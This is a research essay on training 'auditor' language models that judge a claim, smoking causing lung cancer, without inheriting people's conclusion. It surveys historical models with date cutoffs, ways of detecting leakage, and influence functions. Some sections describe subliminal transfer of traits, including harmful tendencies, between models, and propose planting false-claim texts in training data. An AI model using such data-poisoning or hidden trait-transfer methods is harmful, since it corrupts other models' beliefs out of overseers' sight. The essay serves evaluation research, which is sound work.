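Even if an engineer removed every trace of the smoking claim, the absence of those texts might reveal it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar inference from missing papers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and the leading American and British researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

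Flyorov reached the right conclusion without any document that mentioned a bomb, because he knew the field well enough to find the lack of papers on fission strange. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and he knew which physicists should have been writing about it. A reader who had never heard of fission would not have noticed that the papers were missing.

An auditor could be in Flyorov's position. Its corpus might contain long discussions of what asbestos, radon and soot do to the lungs, a chemical analysis of tobacco smoke, and cigarette sales for every year of the twentieth century. If no document discussed what cigarettes do to the lungs, the auditor might reasonably suspect that somebody had removed the ones that did. If it also knew how audits work, it could infer that people accept the missing claim.

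Training probably doesn't make a model good at noticing such gaps. It changes the model in response to the words that are there, so a deleted document produces no change. The model may learn that texts about cigarettes seldom mention lungs, but that isn't the same as inferring that something was removed. Writers leave many things out because they are obvious or dull, so most omissions in a corpus are weak evidence of removal.

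Models have also had trouble noticing what is missing from text in their prompts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to list what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the better models at the time, scored only about 70% on texts of around 5,000 tokens, even though it could compare the two versions directly. An auditor has no original to compare against. Current models may well do better, and one that reasons in writing could work out what such a corpus ought to contain.

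The models in *AbsenceBench* did noticeably better when a placeholder marked each gap. This is a reason not to use Rathi and Radford's marker in an auditor's corpus, or at least not to use it only where the smoking claim used to be. Closing the gaps without a trace would make them harder to notice but would leave some sentences that no longer make sense. An engineer could also create similar gaps elsewhere, for example by deleting what people concluded about coffee, hot baths and a few rejected theories of cancer. An auditor that noticed the gaps would then learn that somebody had withheld several conclusions, but it couldn't tell from the gaps alone which of them people accept.

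## Models trained only on texts older than the conclusion

An engineer can avoid searching for traces of a conclusion by training the auditor only on texts written before people reached it. Such a model is called a *historical language model*, and its *cutoff* is the date its texts end. Most researchers build these models to study old language or to test forecasts, but a cutoff also withholds a conclusion more thoroughly than filtering by topic does. A corpus that ends in 1900 can't contain an insurance price, a warning label or a novel that relies on a discovery from 1950, so nobody has to recognise these traces. The corpus also has no suspicious gap like the one Flyorov noticed, because every subject stops at the same date.

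The cutoff removes later evidence too. British and American doctors published large hospital studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1950, and tobacco tar gave mice tumours in an experiment published in 1953. An auditor with a 1930 cutoff would not know about this research or about the fall in lung cancer after people smoked less. The commissioners would have to put this evidence in the prompt and leave out what the doctors concluded from it.

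A cutoff also can't remove what people already believed before that date. Smokers were calling cigarettes "coffin nails" in the nineteenth century, several American states banned cigarette sales around 1900, and the German doctor Fritz Lickint published statistics linking smoking to lung cancer in 1929. An earlier cutoff would remove more of these hints, but also more of the medical knowledge an auditor needs.

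This method works well when people drew the conclusion long after the evidence appeared. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein explained why in 1915. A training cutoff of 1911 therefore includes the discrepancy but excludes his explanation. No cutoff separates the evidence that smoking is harmful from the conclusion as neatly, because doctors published both in the same papers.

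### How later texts get past a date limit

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. To catch later texts, they built a classifier that checks each document's short sequences of words, since a document that mentions the United Nations Security Council, for example, can't date from 1925.

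Some later texts got through anyway. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When Levine and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. (Their announcement credits this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another.)

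A leak like this doesn't show up in every answer. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports an answer from talkie that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Someone who asked only that question would have concluded the cutoff had worked.

Later text can enter the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through an introduction or footnote that an editor added to an old book. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI systems sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe scans of old text. These systems are more accurate than conventional software, which makes so many errors in old print that, for the same computing power, a model trained on its output performs only 30% as well as one trained on human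 transcriptions.

Levine and colleagues are developing better filters and planned to release a larger model in summer 2026. In mid-September, their announcement still described the release as planned.

A single mistake about dates can let many later documents into the training data, as a model with an earlier cutoff shows. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed web addresses, ownership stamps and publishers' details, but the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 still leaked into the model, and information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an early version.

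Luo and colleagues traced both facts to the way the Harvard collection records dates. For an ordinary book, the main date is the year of printing. For a journal or an annual report, it can be the year in which the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume from after the First World War was dated 1882. That volume mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia while explaining which territories the new country included. The 1964 law appears in the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

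A search by topic would miss the report on minerals, since nobody would look there for European politics. A similar dating error could ruin an audit of the smoking claim. One of the 1950 hospital studies appeared in the *British Medical Journal*, which began in the nineteenth century. If an engineer dated the whole series by its first volume, the auditor would read the study, its conclusion and decades of articles that relied on it.

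Dating is harder still when the books have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese texts from before 1840, using collections that give at most a dynasty for each work. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the model's most likely next character was the first character of the next reign's name.

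Liu then had a modern language model re-date most of the books individually, and deleted paragraphs that contained later names or dates. He checked the result by searching for signs of late text that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found at least four books that were probably too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. If Liu had searched only for the words on the deletion list, the corpus would have looked clean.

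### Surprise and recall

Researchers can also look for leaks by testing the trained model. One test measures how much a description of an event surprises it. A language model gives every text a probability, and its *surprisingness* in bits per byte is

−log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a model gives a 60-byte description a probability of 1 in 2⁷², the surprisingness is 72/60, or 1.2. Surprisingness should be higher for events after the model's cutoff than for earlier ones, because none of its training texts describe them.

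Luo and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured each model's surprisal, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. TypewriterLM averaged about 1.24 bits per byte on events before its training cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. At those rates, the model assigns a 60-byte description of a later event a probability millions of times lower than one of an earlier event. Descriptions of modern events might be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unusual names, so they ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. Its surprisal stayed roughly flat across the decades, which suggests that the increase in the historical models comes from their cutoffs.

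Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisingness rose for events after 1930, most strongly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

These averages show that a model was trained on much less text about later events, but they can't rule out a few leaks. Liu tested the Chinese model on histories that recount events year by year, and divided how surprising the text was to that model by how surprising it was to a modern one. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But it was already rising before 1840, gradually from a low in the 1770s and faster from the 1820s. The court chronicles that supplied much of the corpus's later text stop in 1820, so the test had detected where the sources ran out, about twenty years before the intended cutoff.

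Adding later court records and books to the training data of a smaller model reduced the increase by about half, although they made up only 2.7% of the text. The test can therefore detect a large body of later writing. But none of Liu's tests would have revealed the late material that remained after cleaning, even though the four late books alone made up about one part in 2,000 of that corpus. The 100,000 sentences about smoking in the earlier example made up only one part in 275,000, so a general test would be very unlikely to reveal them, though a test aimed at cigarettes would have a better chance.

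Luo and colleagues also tested *recall* by describing an event and asking the model what it was and when it happened. They dropped descriptions that contained a year and kept only the 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could identify. Gemini then graded the answers. The strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score didn't require the year.

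| Model and cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Earlier events recalled (relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, 1930, before chat training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, 1930, after chat training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913, before chat training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913, after chat training | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
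| GPT-1900, 1900, after chat training | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

After chat training, TypewriterLM could correctly answer questions, by the relaxed measure, about only a fifth of the events that its corpus was supposed to cover, so its low score on later events is less reassuring than it looks. If leaked events were as easy to recall as the others, a score of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events had leaked (0.6/20.3). The real share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents, or lower, because the relaxed score may include lucky guesses. The benchmark *Chronologic* (2026), which covers 1831–1930, includes questions that a model should decline to answer because they require information nobody had at the time.

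Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict measure, even though its makers show it discussing Roosevelt's presidency. Both results can be right because the test asks about particular events, and talkie might know about Roosevelt without recalling any of those events precisely. Its answers also vary between runs, and in an earlier run of the same test it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933. A score of zero from one run is therefore weak evidence that a model knows nothing about a later period.

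Recall also depends heavily on how developers trained the model to answer. Talkie's strict score on earlier events rose from 2.9% to 34.5% with chat training. The model presumably had much of that knowledge already but didn't produce it when asked. Leaked knowledge might stay hidden in the same way, so researchers who tested an auditor only before chat training could miss it.

### Modern models as teachers and judges

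To make a historical model answer questions, developers have to finetune it on sample questions and answers. Modern people or modern models usually write these samples, which can reintroduce later knowledge that the cutoff removed.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias of the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers to new prompts and trained it towards the ones the judge preferred. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that the AI feedback makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the second stage, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article.

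A modern judge can pass on a conclusion to a historical model without writing any text, by choosing between the model's own answers. Suppose a singer asks the model whether to give up cigarettes, and it produces one answer that recommends a milder brand and one that advises quitting. A judge looking for the more helpful answer would probably choose the second. After enough choices like this, the model could learn to advise against smoking.

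Luo and colleagues restricted their training answers much more tightly. They took each answer from a passage written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer containing a word or number that wasn't in the passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions and used it to produce most of a set of 287,860 question-answer pairs, though a modern model still filtered the pairs.

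The rule keeps out modern words but not necessarily modern claims. Suppose a passage describes a man smoking by the fire while his doctor looks for the cause of the cancer in his lung. The rule would allow "Smoking is the cause of cancer of the lung" because that sentence uses only words from the passage and a few function words. An answer copied closely from the passage wouldn't make that claim, so the protection also depends on how freely the writer may rearrange the words.

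*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser method, for models used in economics. A modern model screens the training examples and keeps only those that are "timeless", meaning they contain no real people or events, dates, or facts that could become outdated. This makes sense for keeping future share prices out of a model. It would be a poor way to withhold the smoking claim, because a modern model may well classify "smoking causes lung cancer" as timeless.

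### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can sometimes pass on a preference through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers, then finetuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy came to prefer owls too. Other traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, transferred in the same way.

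The effect generally appeared only when the model that wrote the numbers (the teacher) and the model that trained on them (the student) came from the same original model.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its liking for owls, and let the student still have the original parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each parameter affects the output. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by αJᵀJδ, where α is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

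δ · (αJᵀJδ) = α|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models start with different parameters, because the same parameter can do something different in each.

Talkie and TypewriterLM don't share a starting point with Claude, because their developers trained them from scratch, so subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger for them than what Claude openly writes or prefers. It would be a larger danger if the commissioners taught the withheld conclusion to a copy of their auditor, perhaps to see how its answers changed, and then used that copy to write harmless-looking practice questions for the original, even if they checked the questions for references to smoking.

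### Values without dates

Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913 and that these would be hard to detect, since researchers would have to prompt for particular answers and then judge them. An event has a date, so a model that describes the 1964 Civil Rights Act must have learned of it from a later text. Attitudes rarely give such clear evidence. If a model with a 1913 cutoff advised against smoking, it might have learned this from a modern judge or from temperance campaigners of the period.

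A general distrust of cigarettes could bias how a model reads the hospital figures, even if the commissioners searched its corpus for every mention of lung cancer and found none from after the cutoff.

### Can a historical model make a later discovery?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If the model succeeded and the theory had not leaked into its training data, this would be a clear case of independent derivation. The task is also harder than an audit, because the model would have to come up with the theory, whereas an auditor only has to judge a claim it is given.

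This test doesn't work on a modern model, because its training data already contains the conclusion. One alternative is to hide the clues that would let the model recognise the case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an attempt with a 20-billion-parameter model. In each of five cases, two invented and three from the history of science, the model had to pick which of two explanations was a reinterpretation of the problem. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time, about chance, with the names replaced.

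Relativity was the exception, which the model got right every time, even without the names, because it could recognise the formula. Disguising the smoking case could fail in the same way. If the commissioners called cigarettes "product A" and lung cancer "disease B", an auditor might still recognise a famous set of hospital figures. A model with an early enough cutoff can't recognise the figures because it has never encountered them.

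Michael Hla tried something close to Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900. He trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to teach it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. These included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model had to work out why the physics it had learned failed. That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version did better.

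This score isn't good evidence that GPT-1900 rediscovered modern physics. The training rewarded it for explaining this kind of contradiction, so the score partly reflects that training. Luo and colleagues also note that Hla's chat training used answers that modern models had written freely. Even without these problems, the choice of observations would have helped the model. A physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results mattered, while GPT-1900 received the ones that turned out to require a new theory.

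The evidence about smoking in a historical auditor's prompt would give a similar hint, unless the commissioners added comparable figures for other suspected causes, such as coal fires and motor traffic.

Current historical models are probably too weak to use this evidence well. When Levine and colleagues showed their models examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. Luo and colleagues tested models on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. TypewriterLM got 43% right, talkie got 56%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters got 77%. Such comparisons are somewhat unfair to models trained on old prose, but the modern model still did better when Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in an older style. Its score fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to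 40%.

Poor judgement can weaken the evidence from an auditor's agreement more than leakage does. By the earlier formula, if an auditor inherits no endorsement but judges correctly only 55% of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (0.55/0.45). The ratio is 1.5 for a modern auditor that inherits its endorsement half the time and otherwise judges correctly 80% of the time.

Larger historical models should do better, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. A later cutoff would allow more text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, all before the 1950 hospital studies. But German researchers had published studies linking smoking to lung cancer by 1943, so an auditor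 with a 1946 cutoff could still have encountered the claim.

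## Testing whether an auditor has inherited a conclusion

Smoking does cause lung cancer, so a good auditor should endorse that claim even if its corpus is perfectly clean. Its endorsement therefore doesn't show that the conclusion leaked, and commissioners who treated every endorsement as a sign of leakage would reject their best auditors.

The auditor's stated reasons don't establish where its verdict came from. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 70B the opening of Zoom's September 2019 call with investors and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. One risk it listed was competition as "more companies shift to remote work". The same answer mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have named in September 2019, so the remark about remote work may also have come from later texts. Without the mention of COVID-19, a reader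 would have had no way to tell whether the model had inferred the shift from the trends of 2019.

### Knowledge the evidence could not have supplied

A forecast has *lookahead bias* if it draws on information from after the date at which the forecaster is supposed to stand. Sarkar and Vafa split an outcome into a part that somebody could have predicted at the time and an error ε that nobody could. A forecast is biased in this sense if it correlates with ε:

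Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0

They therefore tested Llama on unpredictable events. When it forecast company risks for 2020 from 1,000 investor calls held in late 2019, 6.8% of its answers contained the word "COVID-19", although they had instructed it to use only information available at the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.2%. Llama also picked the winners of very close US House elections 70–80% of the time.

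Whoever commissions an audit could ask the auditor about facts that medical evidence could not reveal, such as what the law requires cigarette packets to show. An auditor that knows the answer must have read downstream texts, or something that describes them.

A correct answer on these tests proves that something leaked, but a wrong answer doesn't rule out a leak, a limit Sarkar and Vafa stress about their own tests. Even an auditor that knows about the packets may have judged the smoking claim on the evidence.

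Sarkar and Vafa also point out a leak that no search of the documents would find. Suppose a corpus contains only old news about firms that still exist. Every article is old enough, but the selection reflects later knowledge, and a model trained on it will overrate small firms because the ones that failed are missing. An engineer who knows that smoking causes lung cancer could leak that conclusion in the same way, by keeping the careful studies that found a link and discarding the others as poor work.

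### What a model scores without knowing the answer

Suppose an auditor that has seen no medical evidence gives the smoking claim a probability of 70%. This doesn't by itself show leakage, because a model that hadn't picked up the conclusion even indirectly might also give a probability above 50%. It could reasonably infer that inhaling any kind of smoke is probably harmful.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured this problem in economics. They gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% (at an annual rate). They scored the answers by *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model leaned more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2% than for a randomly chosen quarter without. Random answers score 0.5 and perfect ones score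 1.

For comparison, they needed models trained only on text written before the outcomes. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) had built a suitable series, ChronoGPT, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained the first model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on later text and saved a version for each year up to 2024. The training text for the 2011 version can't include reports of growth in 2015.

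That 2011 version nevertheless reached an AUC of 0.64. Its training data could have included some of the answers, since 47 of the 100 quarters fell before its cutoff, but it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to associations with dates and eras. However, the AUC was below 0.5, at 0.48, when they put each question to a version whose training data ended before the outcome was known.

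Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them beat the 0.48 by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for seven comparisons. But the weakest, at 0.66, was barely ahead of the 2011 version, and none of the seven was reliably better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, which scored 0.64 and could have been trained on text about almost every outcome. The larger models have probably memorized which years were good, but measuring their scores from 0.5 would overstate how much they memorized.

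The equivalent for an audit is a model trained without the downstream texts or the evidence. If that model gives the smoking claim a probability of 60%, and an auditor that has seen no evidence gives it 70%, the leak is 10 points, not the 20 points found by comparing the auditor with a 50% baseline.

It is also easier to show that a model remembers something than to show that it uses the memory. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimated how likely a model was to have already absorbed the outcome for each company and date by asking about it with no other information. The model's forecasts of both share prices and company investment were more accurate where this likelihood was high, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant for dates after the model's training data ended.

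Other results suggest a smaller effect. He et al. used news to predict the next day's share prices. Trading on the predictions of their small time-limited models earned about as much for the risk taken as trading on those of a much larger Llama model that could have been trained on text from after the prediction dates. Arunkumar et al. found that models with possible knowledge of the outcomes improved forecasts of economic growth by at most 3.4%. With their data, they could reliably have detected only an improvement of 8.8% or more, so it remains unclear whether such knowledge improves forecasts.

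An audit of one conclusion provides even less data, because it produces a single verdict. To learn whether an auditor uses what it has picked up, the commissioners would have to test it on many claims whose truth they already know.

### Whether a model has seen a particular text

*Membership inference* means using a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. One common score, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the 20% of tokens in the text that the model found least likely. A text that the model has seen should contain fewer very unlikely tokens, and so score higher.

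Commissioners who hadn't trained the auditor themselves might use such a score to find out whether its training data included the 1950 hospital studies. But a text can also be unsurprising because its style is familiar. Arunkumar and colleagues could check this on OLMo-2, because its pretraining corpus is open to search. They searched the corpus for distinctive 14-word passages from documents of the US central bank's interest-rate committee. For documents released up to 2022, they found passages from 183 of 189 short public statements, but from only 69 of 183 sets of minutes.

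The Min-K% score mostly picked up the era and type of a document. It distinguished the documents the researchers found from the others with an AUC of 0.77, but it distinguished statements from minutes even better, with an AUC of 0.83. When the researchers compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC for the documents they found fell from 0.77 to 0.54, which is consistent with guessing.

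Engineers who built the corpus can and should search it. Neither method helps much with the smoking claim, though, because that leak doesn't depend on any particular text.

### Tracing a verdict to training documents

*Influence functions* estimate which training documents pushed a model towards an answer. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers approximate the result from the finished model. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is

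I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) measures how badly the model predicts z, and ∇L(z) lists how L(z) would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If similar changes would improve the model's predictions of both z and q, learning z helped the model produce q. The matrix H describes how much each change would worsen the model's predictions of the rest of the training data. A high score means the model would have been less likely to give the answer if z had been left out of training. H is far too big to invert for a large model, so the methods in use replace it with a simpler approximation.

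Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for facts in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that support a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, and checked whether influence scores pointed to the sentences. On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned both of its names, such as Warsaw and Poland. In the models trained on Wikipedia, one of the better methods returned sentences with only one of the two names 66% of the time, and with both 19% of the time.

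For the smoking verdict, a list like that would be full of sentences that mention cigarettes or lung cancer but not both, and it would be hard to tell whether they were evidence, downstream texts or neither. Larger models don't seem to solve this. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

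Scattered hints are harder still, because each one matters so little on its own. In the earlier example, 100 hints that people accept a claim should together multiply the odds on the claim by 2.95. Removing one hint lowers this only to 2.947, because the other 99 are still there. If an engineer measured this effect separately for each hint, the effects would add up to about 0.25, while removing all 100 hints at once lowers the factor by 1.95, to 1.

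Influence scores may still be useful for finding large groups of texts. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small models learn a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it. For each of 15 patterns, they removed the 60,000 such sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

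This work was about grammar, and a belief about cigarettes may spread through a corpus differently. But an engineer could use the same method to find traces of the smoking claim that a word list would miss. The engineer would then have to sort the results by hand, since the hospital figures should also strongly influence the verdict.

### Removing the traces step by step

The most direct test is to remove the suspected texts and train the auditor again. Two studies have done this for simple facts.

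In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to points in OLMo 2's training when it had just learned a set of facts, such as the capital of France. They replaced the most recent documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17–44% of the text.

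In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English-trained model on different versions of a Persian corpus. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with five possible answers each.

| Persian training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (English only) | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
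| Without sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions Einstein | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The last row shows that the loss came from the missing facts, not from the smaller amount of text. The third row suggests that the model could connect Einstein with Princeton across neighbouring sentences.

Both studies chose texts by the names in them, whereas the design proposed here sorts texts by how they convey the conclusion. Engineers train matched auditors on corpora from which they remove, in turn, the explicit statements of the smoking claim, the texts that cite the original studies, the policy texts and the remarks that presuppose the claim. A second series also lacks the medical evidence, and a third loses the same amount of unrelated text. The percentages are invented and show the average probability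 that the auditors assign to the claim.

| Removed so far | Evidence kept | Evidence removed too | Unrelated text removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Explicit statements | 95% | 88% | 98% |
| Citing texts as well | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Policy texts as well | 88% | 73% | 97% |
| Presupposing remarks as well | 80% | 60% | 97% |

An audit with an ordinary filter would stop at the second row, where the auditor is 95% confident. Removing the downstream texts lowers this to 80%, so those texts had multiplied the odds by almost 5 (from 4 to 19). The evidence raises the probability from 60% to 80% in the last row, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. In this invented case, leakage raised the auditor's confidence more than the evidence did.

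The remaining 60% could be a sensible guess about smoke, or it could come from traces the engineers missed. The engineers could test this by asking the same auditor about smoking the leaves of an imaginary plant. If it also answers 60% for that plant, it is probably guessing.

The order in which engineers remove the kinds of text would confound a comparison between them. In the earlier example, cutting 1,000 hints to 100 hardly changes what an auditor should believe, while cutting 100 to 10 changes it a lot. Whatever the engineers remove last will therefore tend to look most important. They could vary the order, or add each kind of text back alone to the fully filtered corpus.

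Some policy texts also contain real evidence, such as cancer rates after a tax rise. If the engineers removed these texts without first moving the figures to the body of evidence, they would mistake the effect of losing those figures for leakage.

Results can also vary by chance. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same training on the same data, so they ran each version of this experiment five times. Doing the same for the 14 corpora in the table would take 70 training runs. That is feasible only with small models, which may be worse than a large auditor at putting scattered hints together.

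### Planting a false conclusion

Stepwise removal shows how far downstream texts move an auditor towards a true conclusion. The commissioners most need to know how often such texts would make it endorse a false conclusion, which is close to what λ measures. They can find out by planting texts that build on false conclusions without stating them. This is also a proposal, though it has partial precedents. Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents about true facts earlier in training, and the model learned more of those facts early. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims, but their documents also stated the claims outright.

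Engineers would invent 100 false claims about things that don't exist, such as that a food dye named veltrine causes kidney stones. They would write realistic evidence against each claim, such as hospital figures showing that people who eat the dye get no more kidney stones than anyone else. They would also write downstream texts that presuppose each claim without stating it, including warning labels, doctors' questionnaires and jokes. One auditor would be trained on the downstream texts for half of the claims, and a second auditor on those for the other half. Each claim would then get one verdict from an auditor trained on its downstream texts and one from an auditor that wasn't.

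Let c be the share of false claims that the auditors endorse without planted texts, and e the share they endorse with them. By the earlier formula, e = λ + (1 − λ)c, so

λ = (e − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose the auditors endorse 20 of the 100 claims without planted texts and 44 with them (both numbers are invented). Then λ = 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. If they are as good at recognising true claims as at rejecting false ones, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 4 for an auditor that inherited nothing. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 100 claims. The 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.16 to 0.44, which puts the likelihood ratio between about 1.6 and 2.5.

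The planted claims might differ from the one under audit in ways that distort the estimate of λ. Slocum and colleagues found that models take up plausible claims far more readily than implausible ones, so a set of silly claims would make λ look too small, as would evidence that refutes the claims too clearly. When people are wrong about something for decades, the evidence against their belief is usually patchy or easy to misread, and an auditor might fall back on what everyone seems to believe.

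Careless planting could have the opposite effect, because some downstream texts are also evidence. An auditor swayed by an insurer's long record of profits from charging veltrine eaters more would be reasoning well. The engineers should therefore plant only texts that show only that people accept the conclusion, such as the warning labels.

The amount of planted text also matters, because an auditor might ignore 100 remarks about veltrine but be convinced by 100,000. A single λ is therefore hard to interpret without the number of remarks planted. The engineers could plant different amounts for different claims, plot λ against the number of remarks, and read off the value for a conclusion that has left about as many traces as the smoking claim. They would also have to scatter the remarks through the pretraining data, as real remarks are scattered.

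The same method can measure inherited rejections. The engineers would invent true claims, supply good evidence for them, and plant texts by people who believe the claims are false. An auditor that often rejected the claims because of these texts would be a poor judge of whether smoking is harmful if the filter had left the cigarette companies' denials in its corpus.
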